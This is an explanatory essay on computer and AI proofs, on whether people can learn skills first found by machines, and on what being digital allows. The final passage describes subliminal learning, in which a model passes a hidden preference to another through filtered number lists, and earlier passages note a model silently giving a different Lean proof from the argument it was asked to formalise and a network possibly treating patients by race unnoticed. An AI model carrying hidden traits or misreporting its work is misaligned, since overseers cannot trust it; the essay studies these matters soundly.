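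They did the first part largely by hand. They gave each country a score of six minus the number of its neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner of the map, these scores always add up to twelve. They then moved points between nearby countries according to several hundred rules. This doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive score. They went through the possible surroundings of such a country and found an arrangement from the list every time.

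A computer did the second part. Each arrangement has a ring of up to fourteen countries around it. There are 199,291 ways to colour a ring of fourteen, if colourings that differ only by swapping colours throughout count as the same. The program tested whether each colouring could be extended to the arrangement inside, possibly after exchanging two colours along a chain of countries. The whole job took about 1,200 hours of computing time in 1976.

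The part of the proof done by hand was at least as hard to check as the computer's part, though most of the public argument was about the computer. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read it in the 1990s and gave up. They found it easier to make their own proof on the same plan. Their proof used 633 arrangements and 32 rules, and it also needed a computer.

### Is a computer check an experiment?

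The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians count as a proof. No one had read through the whole proof. Mathematicians believed the crucial part because a computer had run and given an answer, and they trusted the computer because of physics, engineering and past experience. He concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment.

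Tymoczko compared this with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. At first the others check Simon's results. Later his arguments get too long for them to check, and they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was logically the same kind of step, although there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

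Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people survey a proof to check that it is one, but surveying is not part of what makes it a proof. If so, Appel and Haken used a new instrument for checking without changing the concept of proof. Tyler Burge went further in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Someone who works through a long proof relies on her memory of the earlier lines, but nobody concludes that she knows the theorem by experiment. Her memory preserves her justification without adding evidence. Burge thought another person's word or a computer's output could do the same, as long as there was no particular reason to doubt it.

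Burge's argument shows at most that such knowledge need not be empirical. The program may still have faults, and a mathematician who has seen many programs fail has reason to doubt it. But Tymoczko's argument has little to do with computers. If a few thousand clerks had worked through the 1,834 arrangements with pencils, the mathematicians would have had to trust the clerks. Mathematicians are in much the same position with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it, mostly without computers, in journal articles totaling more than ten thousand pages, and few people, if any, have read them all.

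In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, greatly reduced what mathematicians had to take on trust. He rewrote the whole proof, including the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand, in the formal language of a program called Coq. Every step in such a language must follow a fixed rule, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that it does. Gonthier proved in Coq that his procedure for testing arrangements could never give a wrong answer, and then ran the procedure inside Coq.

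To accept the theorem, a reader now has to trust that Gonthier stated it correctly, that the kernel is sound and that the computer worked, instead of trusting hundreds of pages of hand-checked cases and some special-purpose code. Tymoczko could still object that the proof relies on a physical machine, but the same kernel also checks many unrelated proofs, so people have many chances to notice a fault in it.

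### Two hundred terabytes

The arrangements in the four-colour proof came from an idea that people had worked out, but Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek left far more to the machine in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2016). A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could say whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

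A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and Heule and his colleagues gave one that anyone can check, but none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The number 7,825 is the largest member of seven triples, including (625, 7,800, 7,825) and (5,180, 5,865, 7,825). If 625 and 7,800 are both red while 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, then 7,825 can't be either colour. The proof has to show that every colouring that works up to 7,824 leads to such a clash at 7,825.

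There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits, so nobody could try them all. The program split the problem into about a million cases by fixing the colours of a few well-chosen numbers, and then worked out what followed in each case. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red. When some number would have to be both colours, the program ruled out every colouring that shared the choices that led there. The computation took about two days on 800 processors.

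The program was complicated and could have had faults, so it also recorded what it had ruled out, line by line. This certificate was almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 25 characters a second without stopping would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

The checker can be a much simpler program because it doesn't have to find the proof. An ordinary line states that certain colours can't occur together. To check it, the program assumes that they do and follows the forced colours until it reaches a contradiction. If it doesn't reach one, it rejects the line. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked the result again with a program that they had proved correct in Coq.

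A child could follow any single line of this certificate, but reading all of it would not explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at another number, and there may be no explanation shorter than the calculation itself.

### The AI proofs of 2026

The first big AI claim of the year concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always stay smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September. The company supplied a written paper and a version in Lean, a language for formal proofs like Coq.

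In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. According to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the official statement of the problem allows this, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have shown that it can, but they had not yet released a file of numbers that others need to check a key step.

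The written paper is 166 pages long. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026) reports that several mathematicians called it almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He also said there is a consensus that the result is correct, because the Lean code compiled, which means Lean accepted every step.

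The code and the paper contained different arguments. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use a school exercise to show how this can happen. They gave an AI model an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model instead returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

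Bastounis and colleagues found two estimates in OpenAI's paper that don't match the code. One relies on four extra derivatives of a function where the code needs five, and for the other the code proves a different bound by a different method. They argue that the code supports the theorem but not the written argument, so the paper needs ordinary refereeing, though they don't claim that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

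In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but didn't understand any of them. Later that month the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast programs can solve certain search problems. It also claimed progress on the Yang–Mills problem in physics, but outsiders couldn't judge that claim because the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it.

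The largest claim came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number. Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the error in this estimate depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is his guess that these points all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Computers had found trillions of them on the line, but there are infinitely many, so they can't all be checked individually.

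Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) explains what they checked. Experts had already examined the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

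Agreement among several independent checkers is better evidence than most theorems get. A referee can accept a plausible but wrong step, whereas the checkers would all need faults that let through the same error.

The evidence of understanding is much weaker. Alpöge warned in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

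### Could people have found these proofs?

In principle, if we set aside limits of time and paper, a person could find any proof that Lean accepts. She could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length and apply the kernel's rules to each, and, as with the bicycle lock, she could tell when she had succeeded. So the fact that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years doesn't show that people couldn't. Calegari borrowed a similar picture from the mathematician Daniel Litt, of a library containing every possible book, and said that Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf.

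Claude didn't search this way, and a person who did would find no proof before the stars burned out. But mathematicians working in their usual way might have found at least one of these proofs, because they were already close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Martin Hairer told NPR that everybody expected it to be the next great prize problem to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge were working towards it with AI tools, and Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew about their approach, which OpenAI denies.

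OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours, and they produced around 130 billion word fragments. A person writing one fragment a second for two thousand hours a year would need about 18,000 years to write as much. The definition of superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues allows its human experts more than ten times that much working time. Nobody knows whether those experts would have found the proof, but a large group of people could do that amount of work.

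The Riemann hypothesis may allow a direct comparison between human and AI proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still examining. If it is right, a person has also found a proof, and if it is wrong, that shows at most that people had not found one by November 2026. Alpöge also chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, before Claude went ahead of him.

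Checking a proof raises fewer doubts. A clerk could apply the kernel's rules, and any number of people can share this cumulative task. At a minute a line, 142 people could read 17 million lines in a year. Applying every rule by hand would take far longer, because each line of Lean stands for many smaller steps that the software fills in, but it would be the same kind of work. In practice, software also checks proofs much more reliably than people do.

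### Long proofs and hard proofs

The remaining question is understanding, and here people often confuse length with difficulty. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up little more than a hundred journal pages, yet most professional mathematicians would need years of further study to follow it. The certificate for the Pythagorean triples is as long as a large library, but following it requires no mathematical training.

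Much of the Riemann proof's length was avoidable. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier put it at more than 250,000, but then admitted that this was a joke. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions in Lean. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000. At a minute a line, one person would need 142 working years to read the original, but only about eight months to read the shortest version.

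She might still not understand it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed that the compact version passed its checks, and he has been writing an explanation of the ideas with the help of several AI models. The explanation had reached 265 pages and was still missing some steps. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) builds on this work to give a short derivation, but acknowledges that it doesn't derive one of the bounds it needs. These are signs of slow progress within two weeks of the announcement. They don't show that people have understood the proof, but they also give no reason to think that people can't.

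There is also little sign yet that software understands something here that people don't. Lean's kernel checks steps without regard to which of them matter. Claude may have had something more like insight when it found the key steps, but if so, nobody had yet got it to produce a full explanation that mathematicians could follow. Whether some explanations could be impossible for any human to understand is a separate question from whether people have understood one proof.

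Some proofs have to be long, however. Suppose there were a formula that took the length of any provable statement and gave a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether a statement had a proof by trying every string of symbols up to that limit. It could use this to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So there is no such formula, and some short statements have only enormously long proofs. For some, even the shortest proof would be too long for any computer that people could build.

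Most mathematicians would hope that the Riemann hypothesis isn't like this. McBurnett quotes a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, asked mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". They may have to wait for the right proof. For decades after Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, people looked for one that someone could check without a computer, but no proposed proof won general acceptance.

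## Skills that machines had first and people then tried to learn

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People often quote her to argue that a program contains no skill that its programmers didn't already have. If they are right, a machine could be faster than its makers, but they could not learn a new skill from it.

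Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that Lovelace's sentence about the Analytical Engine does not contain the word "only". He thought that she had no evidence that the Engine could learn, but that it might have been able to. It was a universal machine, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any later machine that learned.

He also said that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to forget that someone can know a fact without knowing everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page or two and determine the best move in every position, but people who know the rules still have to search for it.

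Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so he found it strange to say, as Lovelace had, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Most AI systems are now made roughly this way. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its mistakes, and run it over a huge number of examples. Lovelace's remark is true of the procedure, since programmers know how to order the machine to make these adjustments. But they couldn't have written the finished numbers themselves, and often can't explain why those numbers work.

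A clerk with a pencil could also make every adjustment, but doing so wouldn't teach her to play chess, just as following Turing's chess program wouldn't. The third of the four tests is whether a human could learn the skill. That is hard to settle by argument, but researchers have tried to answer it by experiment.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Google DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that people did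 not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, which it uses to estimate how promising the possible moves are. A search then follows the promising moves further ahead and settles on one line of play. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along this line with the numbers along a worse line that the search had rejected. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, one for each number, such that

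*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

where *z*⁺ stands for the network's numbers in the better line and *z*⁻ for those in the worse one. The dot means that each number is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. Suppose there were only three numbers, and that at some step they were 2, 5 and 1 in the better line and 2, 3 and 4 in the worse one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would give 5 for the better line and 3 for the worse one. Many lists of weights can meet such conditions, so Schut and colleagues chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. They treated each list as a concept, meaning something that increases when the game follows AlphaZero's plan. They also reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

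Most of the lists were no use for teaching, because they represented ideas that players already knew or applied to only one position. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

They then tested whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished network in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help the pupil more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

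The last filter tested for novelty. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways, and positions from grandmasters' games in 7,857. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in each set of games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every thousand passed both filters. However, "new" here means absent from recorded games, and a grandmaster may know an idea he has never had a chance to play.

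The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

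| Grandmaster | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster developed his bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move helped White because the pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. Players learn early that a queen is worth nine points and a knight and a bishop only six together, so they seldom look for such a plan. The grandmaster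 who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

After training, the players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would leave almost no doubt that the gain was real. But if the average is 0.85 with three concepts unchanged and two worse, the results must vary enough to make the standard error across the thirteen concepts at least 0.3. The results still favour a real improvement, but less strongly.

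It is also unclear what caused the improvement. After a set of puzzles with strange solutions, a player may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it is less likely with top players because they already look for unusual ideas. Giving other grandmasters equally strange puzzles that illustrated different concepts would test this. Schut and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their experiment with the network, but not in the one with people. And because they had discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to a network, the study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero learned.

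Still, the grandmasters probably learned something that no programmer knew how to put into the machine. After training, they missed more than half of the new puzzles, though the study gave them limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest that habit is part of the difficulty. AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than human players do, and it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It also plays for the best move, whereas people may play to exploit a tired opponent. A player could change these habits with practice, so they are not evidence of a skill that people cannot learn.

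### Perfect play without a plan

Endgame tablebases play even better chess than AlphaZero, but nobody has managed to learn much from the hardest of them. A tablebase lists every position with a small number of pieces and gives the result of perfect play from each. A program builds it backwards, starting with the checkmates, then finding every position from which a player can move into one, then the positions where the opponent can't avoid those, and so on. Existing tablebases cover all of the about 420 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

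In one seven-piece chess position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. For most of those moves, a person can see no progress. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, who had studied shorter wins of this kind, thought a grandmaster would be no better at them than someone who had learned the game the day before.

Simpler tablebases have helped people learn. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet the computer scientist Ken Thompson that he could win with a king and queen against a king and rook, with a computer defending from a tablebase. Experts considered this an easy win, and perfect play would have taken 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the fifty moves that the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position. He still didn't play perfectly, but he won by capturing the rook on the fiftieth move.

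Nobody knows whether players could do the same with the 549-move win. There may be a plan that nobody has noticed, or the shortest explanation of the moves may be the calculation itself, as with the certificate for the Pythagorean triples. If there is no plan, the software's play contains no insight that people have missed. The software looks up each move in a tablebase, and a person with an enormous printed copy could do that too. So the two differ only in quantity, even though no one could learn to play the tablebase's longest wins from memory.

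### Men's and women's retinas

A photograph of the retina shows the blood vessels at the back of the eye and the pale disc where the optic nerve leaves it. Eye doctors examine such photographs for signs of disease, but did not know that they also showed the patient's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could identify it. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* gives the size of their training set as 1,779,020 photographs. *Learning from small data* reports that the network scored 0.97 on a measure called the area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.97 means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, each chosen at random, the network would give the man's the higher score for "male" 97 per cent of the time.

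Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had replicated the 2018 result. Other teams have since trained networks to judge sex from fundus photographs, and *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites one with an AUC of 0.93.

Doctors' earlier failure to notice the difference is weak evidence that they couldn't see it, because they had no reason to look. A patient's sex is in the medical record, and the patient is usually in the room. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues first tested whether doctors could see the difference and then tried to teach them to see it.

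Delavari and colleagues first had to find out what to teach people, since a trained network doesn't come with an explanation. They trained their own network on part of a set of 4,746 photographs, leaving out eyes with signs of disease. They then used software that highlights the parts of a photograph that most affect the network's answer. Poplin's team had done this too and found that the optic disc and the blood vessels mattered most. But the highlighting shows only where the important features are. It might mark a blood vessel without showing whether its length, colour or curve affected the answer.

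Delavari and colleagues used the highlighted pictures to propose 14 measurable ways in which men's and women's retinas might differ. They tested these on 100 new photographs, and nine showed significant differences. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five remained significant. In men's eyes, the vessels were longer overall, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

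Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise took part in the teaching experiment. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than guessing, and no better than the others. After a short session on the new features, the ophthalmologists' scores improved by 2.63 standard deviations. This is a very large improvement relative to the variation in people's scores, but the ophthalmologists may still have been far less accurate than the network.

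The experiment showed that the five differences exist and that doctors can learn to use them. The network used the same parts of the eye, so it probably relies on some of them, but it may also rely on others. Ipek Oruc, who led the research, therefore went further than the evidence when she said in VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that the research "opens the black box of AI".

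Measurements that people defined in advance can also give some indication of sex from a retinal photograph. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* follows an earlier study by the same team, which combined features such as the shape of the optic disc, the paths of the vessels and the colour near the disc, and reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the earlier study tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold, about two of 40 measurements would appear to differ between the sexes by chance even if none really did. The AUC is also well below the networks' 0.97, so the networks probably use something these measurements miss.

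### Race in X-rays

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists did not know of any way to do this. The team tested clues the networks might be using, but body mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55 and the patients' diseases gave 0.61, so neither could explain much. Even when the team filtered the images until an expert could no longer tell that they were X-rays, the networks could often still identify the patient's race.

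The worry is that a network trained to diagnose disease might also learn to detect patients' race, and treat them differently without anyone noticing. A doctor checking its work wouldn't be able to see what it had detected.

Later work has explained part of the result. In 2024 William Lotter studied two widely used collections of chest X-rays and found that the way hospitals take and process the images influenced the networks' predictions. To that extent, the networks were relying on how an image was made rather than on the patient's anatomy. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya's networks also did well on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. Researchers have found nothing as specific as the five differences in the retina, so a radiologist who wanted to learn the skill would not know what to practise.

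### Features that people do not see

Experiments with ordinary photographs show how a picture could contain useful information that nobody notices. Tiny changes to a photograph of a dog can make a neural network classify it as a cat, even though people see no difference. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Many regarded them as simple faults in the networks, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes affect patterns that really help identify what is in a picture. They called these patterns non-robust features because a very small change can reverse them.

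In one experiment, researchers made faint changes to photographs until a network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A dog might be labelled "cat", and a ship "horse". In one version they chose the new labels at random, so nothing a person could recognise in a picture gave a clue to its label. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it learned to classify unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint changes must therefore have contained some information about real cats and horses.

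Other researchers have disputed how much this explains. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use such features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, which suggests they may be less informative than Ilyas and colleagues thought.

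*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the networks' clues are less strange than they first appear, and people might learn to notice some of them. The five differences in the retina partly support this idea, because doctors had always been able to see the blood vessels but had never compared their length in men and women.

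A network receives an ordinary photograph as a table of brightness values, and a person could read the same table on paper and tell 137 from 138 without sharper eyes. Detecting the remaining features therefore doesn't require a sense that people lack, such as bees' ability to see ultraviolet light, which human eyes hardly detect.

A simple calculation shows how a pattern that nobody can see may still give the answer. Suppose that 10,000 pixels scattered across a photograph follow a fixed pattern: in men's pictures, half of them are on average one step brighter than in women's, and half are one step darker, on a scale of 256 steps. Each pixel also varies by about 20 steps from one photograph to another for unrelated reasons, so no single pixel tells us anything useful. Now suppose that someone adds up the pixels that should be brighter and subtracts those that should be darker. The small differences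 add up to

10,000 × 1 = 10,000 steps,

while the unrelated variations, if they are independent, mostly cancel and leave only about

20 × √10,000 = 2,000 steps.

The difference between the two sexes is now five times the typical variation, so a person using this total would be wrong on fewer than one photograph in a hundred.

Real networks combine pixels in much more complicated ways, but the steps are still arithmetic that a clerk could do. The fourth test, whether the task depends on what the performer is made of, therefore gives no reason to think only a machine could use these features. Even if engineers gave a network an ultraviolet camera, a person with paper could work from the same readings, so the difference between them would still be one of quantity.

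The comparison with an unaided person is less clear. The ophthalmologists learned to judge by eye what they had missed before, and others may learn more when researchers know what to point out. But some patterns may be too faint and scattered for anyone to learn to see, however long they practise, and for those the machine differs in kind from an unaided person. Someone with the right list of pixels could work out the patient's sex by adding and subtracting for about 28 hours, at ten seconds a pixel, but the photograph would look no different to her afterwards.

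## Being copied, merged and read: what depends on being digital

Someone who adds up pixels for 28 hours can get the same answer as a network, but she can pass on what she knows to a colleague only by teaching him. An engineer can copy the network in minutes, and the copy will have everything the original learned in training. The engineer could also copy a program that ran more slowly than any clerk, so this difference doesn't depend on speed.

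Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow as computers improve. Three of them are differences of quantity. AI systems take in and give out information faster (a language model can take in several books in seconds), think faster and hold more in memory. A person with enough time and paper can make up for all three.

The other three are harder for humans to match. An AI system can move from one computer to another, possibly while running. Its operators can copy it exactly, including its memories, and can pause it or restore an earlier version. Its copies can also share what they learn, either as recordings of their experience or as changes to their networks.

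### Copies and pauses

If an AI agent spends a month learning how a company keeps its accounts, the company can make ten copies of it, and every copy will remember the whole month. A human accountant could only train ten colleagues, who would learn as much as she managed to explain. Genewein and colleagues compare a program's code to DNA and its stored memory to the experiences of a lifetime. The ten copies share both code and memory, while identical twins share only their DNA.

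The company can also save a copy before a risky job and restore it if the job goes wrong. It can train specialists when it needs them and halt them afterwards without losing anything. Exact copying is a difference in kind between software and people, because no amount of teaching gives a pupil her teacher's memories.

Pausing is less foreign to people. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until instruments detect no electrical activity in her brain, then stop her circulation for up to about half an hour. When she wakes up, she can still have her memories. So human memory can survive a complete stop, but only a short one, because cells without oxygen eventually die even in the cold. An operator can halt a program for as long as somebody preserves its data. Genewein and colleagues mention long space voyages as a use for this. Nobody can pause a person for a century because nobody knows how to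 preserve the cells that long, but some future method might make it possible.

### Averaging what copies learn

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks that sharing matters most. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that it is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Thousands of copies can each study different data and work out how they should change their weights. They then all make the average change:

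new weight = old weight + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*)/*n*,

where *c*₁ is the change that the first copy's data calls for, and so on for *n* copies. Suppose that three copies study law, medicine and plumbing, and that one of their weights is 0.50. If the law calls for a change of +0.06, the medicine for −0.02 and the plumbing for +0.02, the average is +0.02. All three copies set the weight to 0.52, so they are identical again and ready for the next batch.

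If the copies average after every small step, they end up where a single copy would if it processed all three batches before each change. Using more copies therefore only makes learning faster. With a thousand subjects, a single copy could learn the same things, but it would take about a thousand times as long.

Hinton's comparison with people also seems at first to be about speed. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they share. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, a blog post about his argument, puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits a second. At that rate, two people would have to talk nonstop for 530 to 810 years to exchange a trillion bits.

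But even then, the listener would not have learned what the speaker knew. She could write down a trillion numbers describing the connections in his brain, but she couldn't set her own connections to match. The numbers wouldn't fit her brain anyway, because no two brains have the same wiring. More time would let her hear all the numbers but not use them, so this part of the difference is one of kind.

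Networks have the same problem unless they start out alike. Take a network that removes the minus sign from any negative number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. It has two neurons, one that multiplies its input by 1 and one that multiplies it by −1. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results. For an input of −5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 5, so the total is 5. A second network does the same job with its neurons in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and 1. Both networks are always correct, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

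Networks that share a starting point usually avoid this, because their neurons tend to keep the same roles. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) describes a 2019 finding that two networks can start out identical and learn from their data in different orders, and every network on the straight line between their weights, including the average at its midpoint, will still work well. For networks trained separately, *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reorders the neurons of one to match the other before averaging. This worked for large image-recognition networks but not for networks with few neurons in each layer. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averaging works without reordering if the layers are wide enough.

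The Korean opinion piece *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), published by OhmyNews, argues that Hinton exaggerates. Its first objection is that chatbots don't change their weights while they talk to people. This is right about the chatbots people use, which mostly learn before their release, so Hinton's argument fits the training of a model better than its daily use. The second is that different hardware rounds numbers differently, so two copies may not calculate exactly the same thing, but this matters little if the copies return to the same weights after every exchange. The third is that one copy may need to raise a weight that another needs to lower, a conflict that averaging the two changes resolves.

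Hinton also compares the largest chatbots, which have a trillion connections, with the brain, which has about 100 trillion. In an interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he suggests that chatbots know more than a person despite having fewer connections because they have a better way of getting knowledge into those connections. But chatbots have also read far more than any person could, which may explain much of what they know. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication may even help people, because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world and one another. Genewein and colleagues, who report his argument, think it is unclear whether AI systems can learn such ideas well enough from human writing.

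### A preference hidden in numbers

Networks can also pass on traits without anyone intending it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass its preference for an animal to another model through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and discard any answer that contains anything besides three-digit numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining answers and never sees the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then say "cat" much more often than before.

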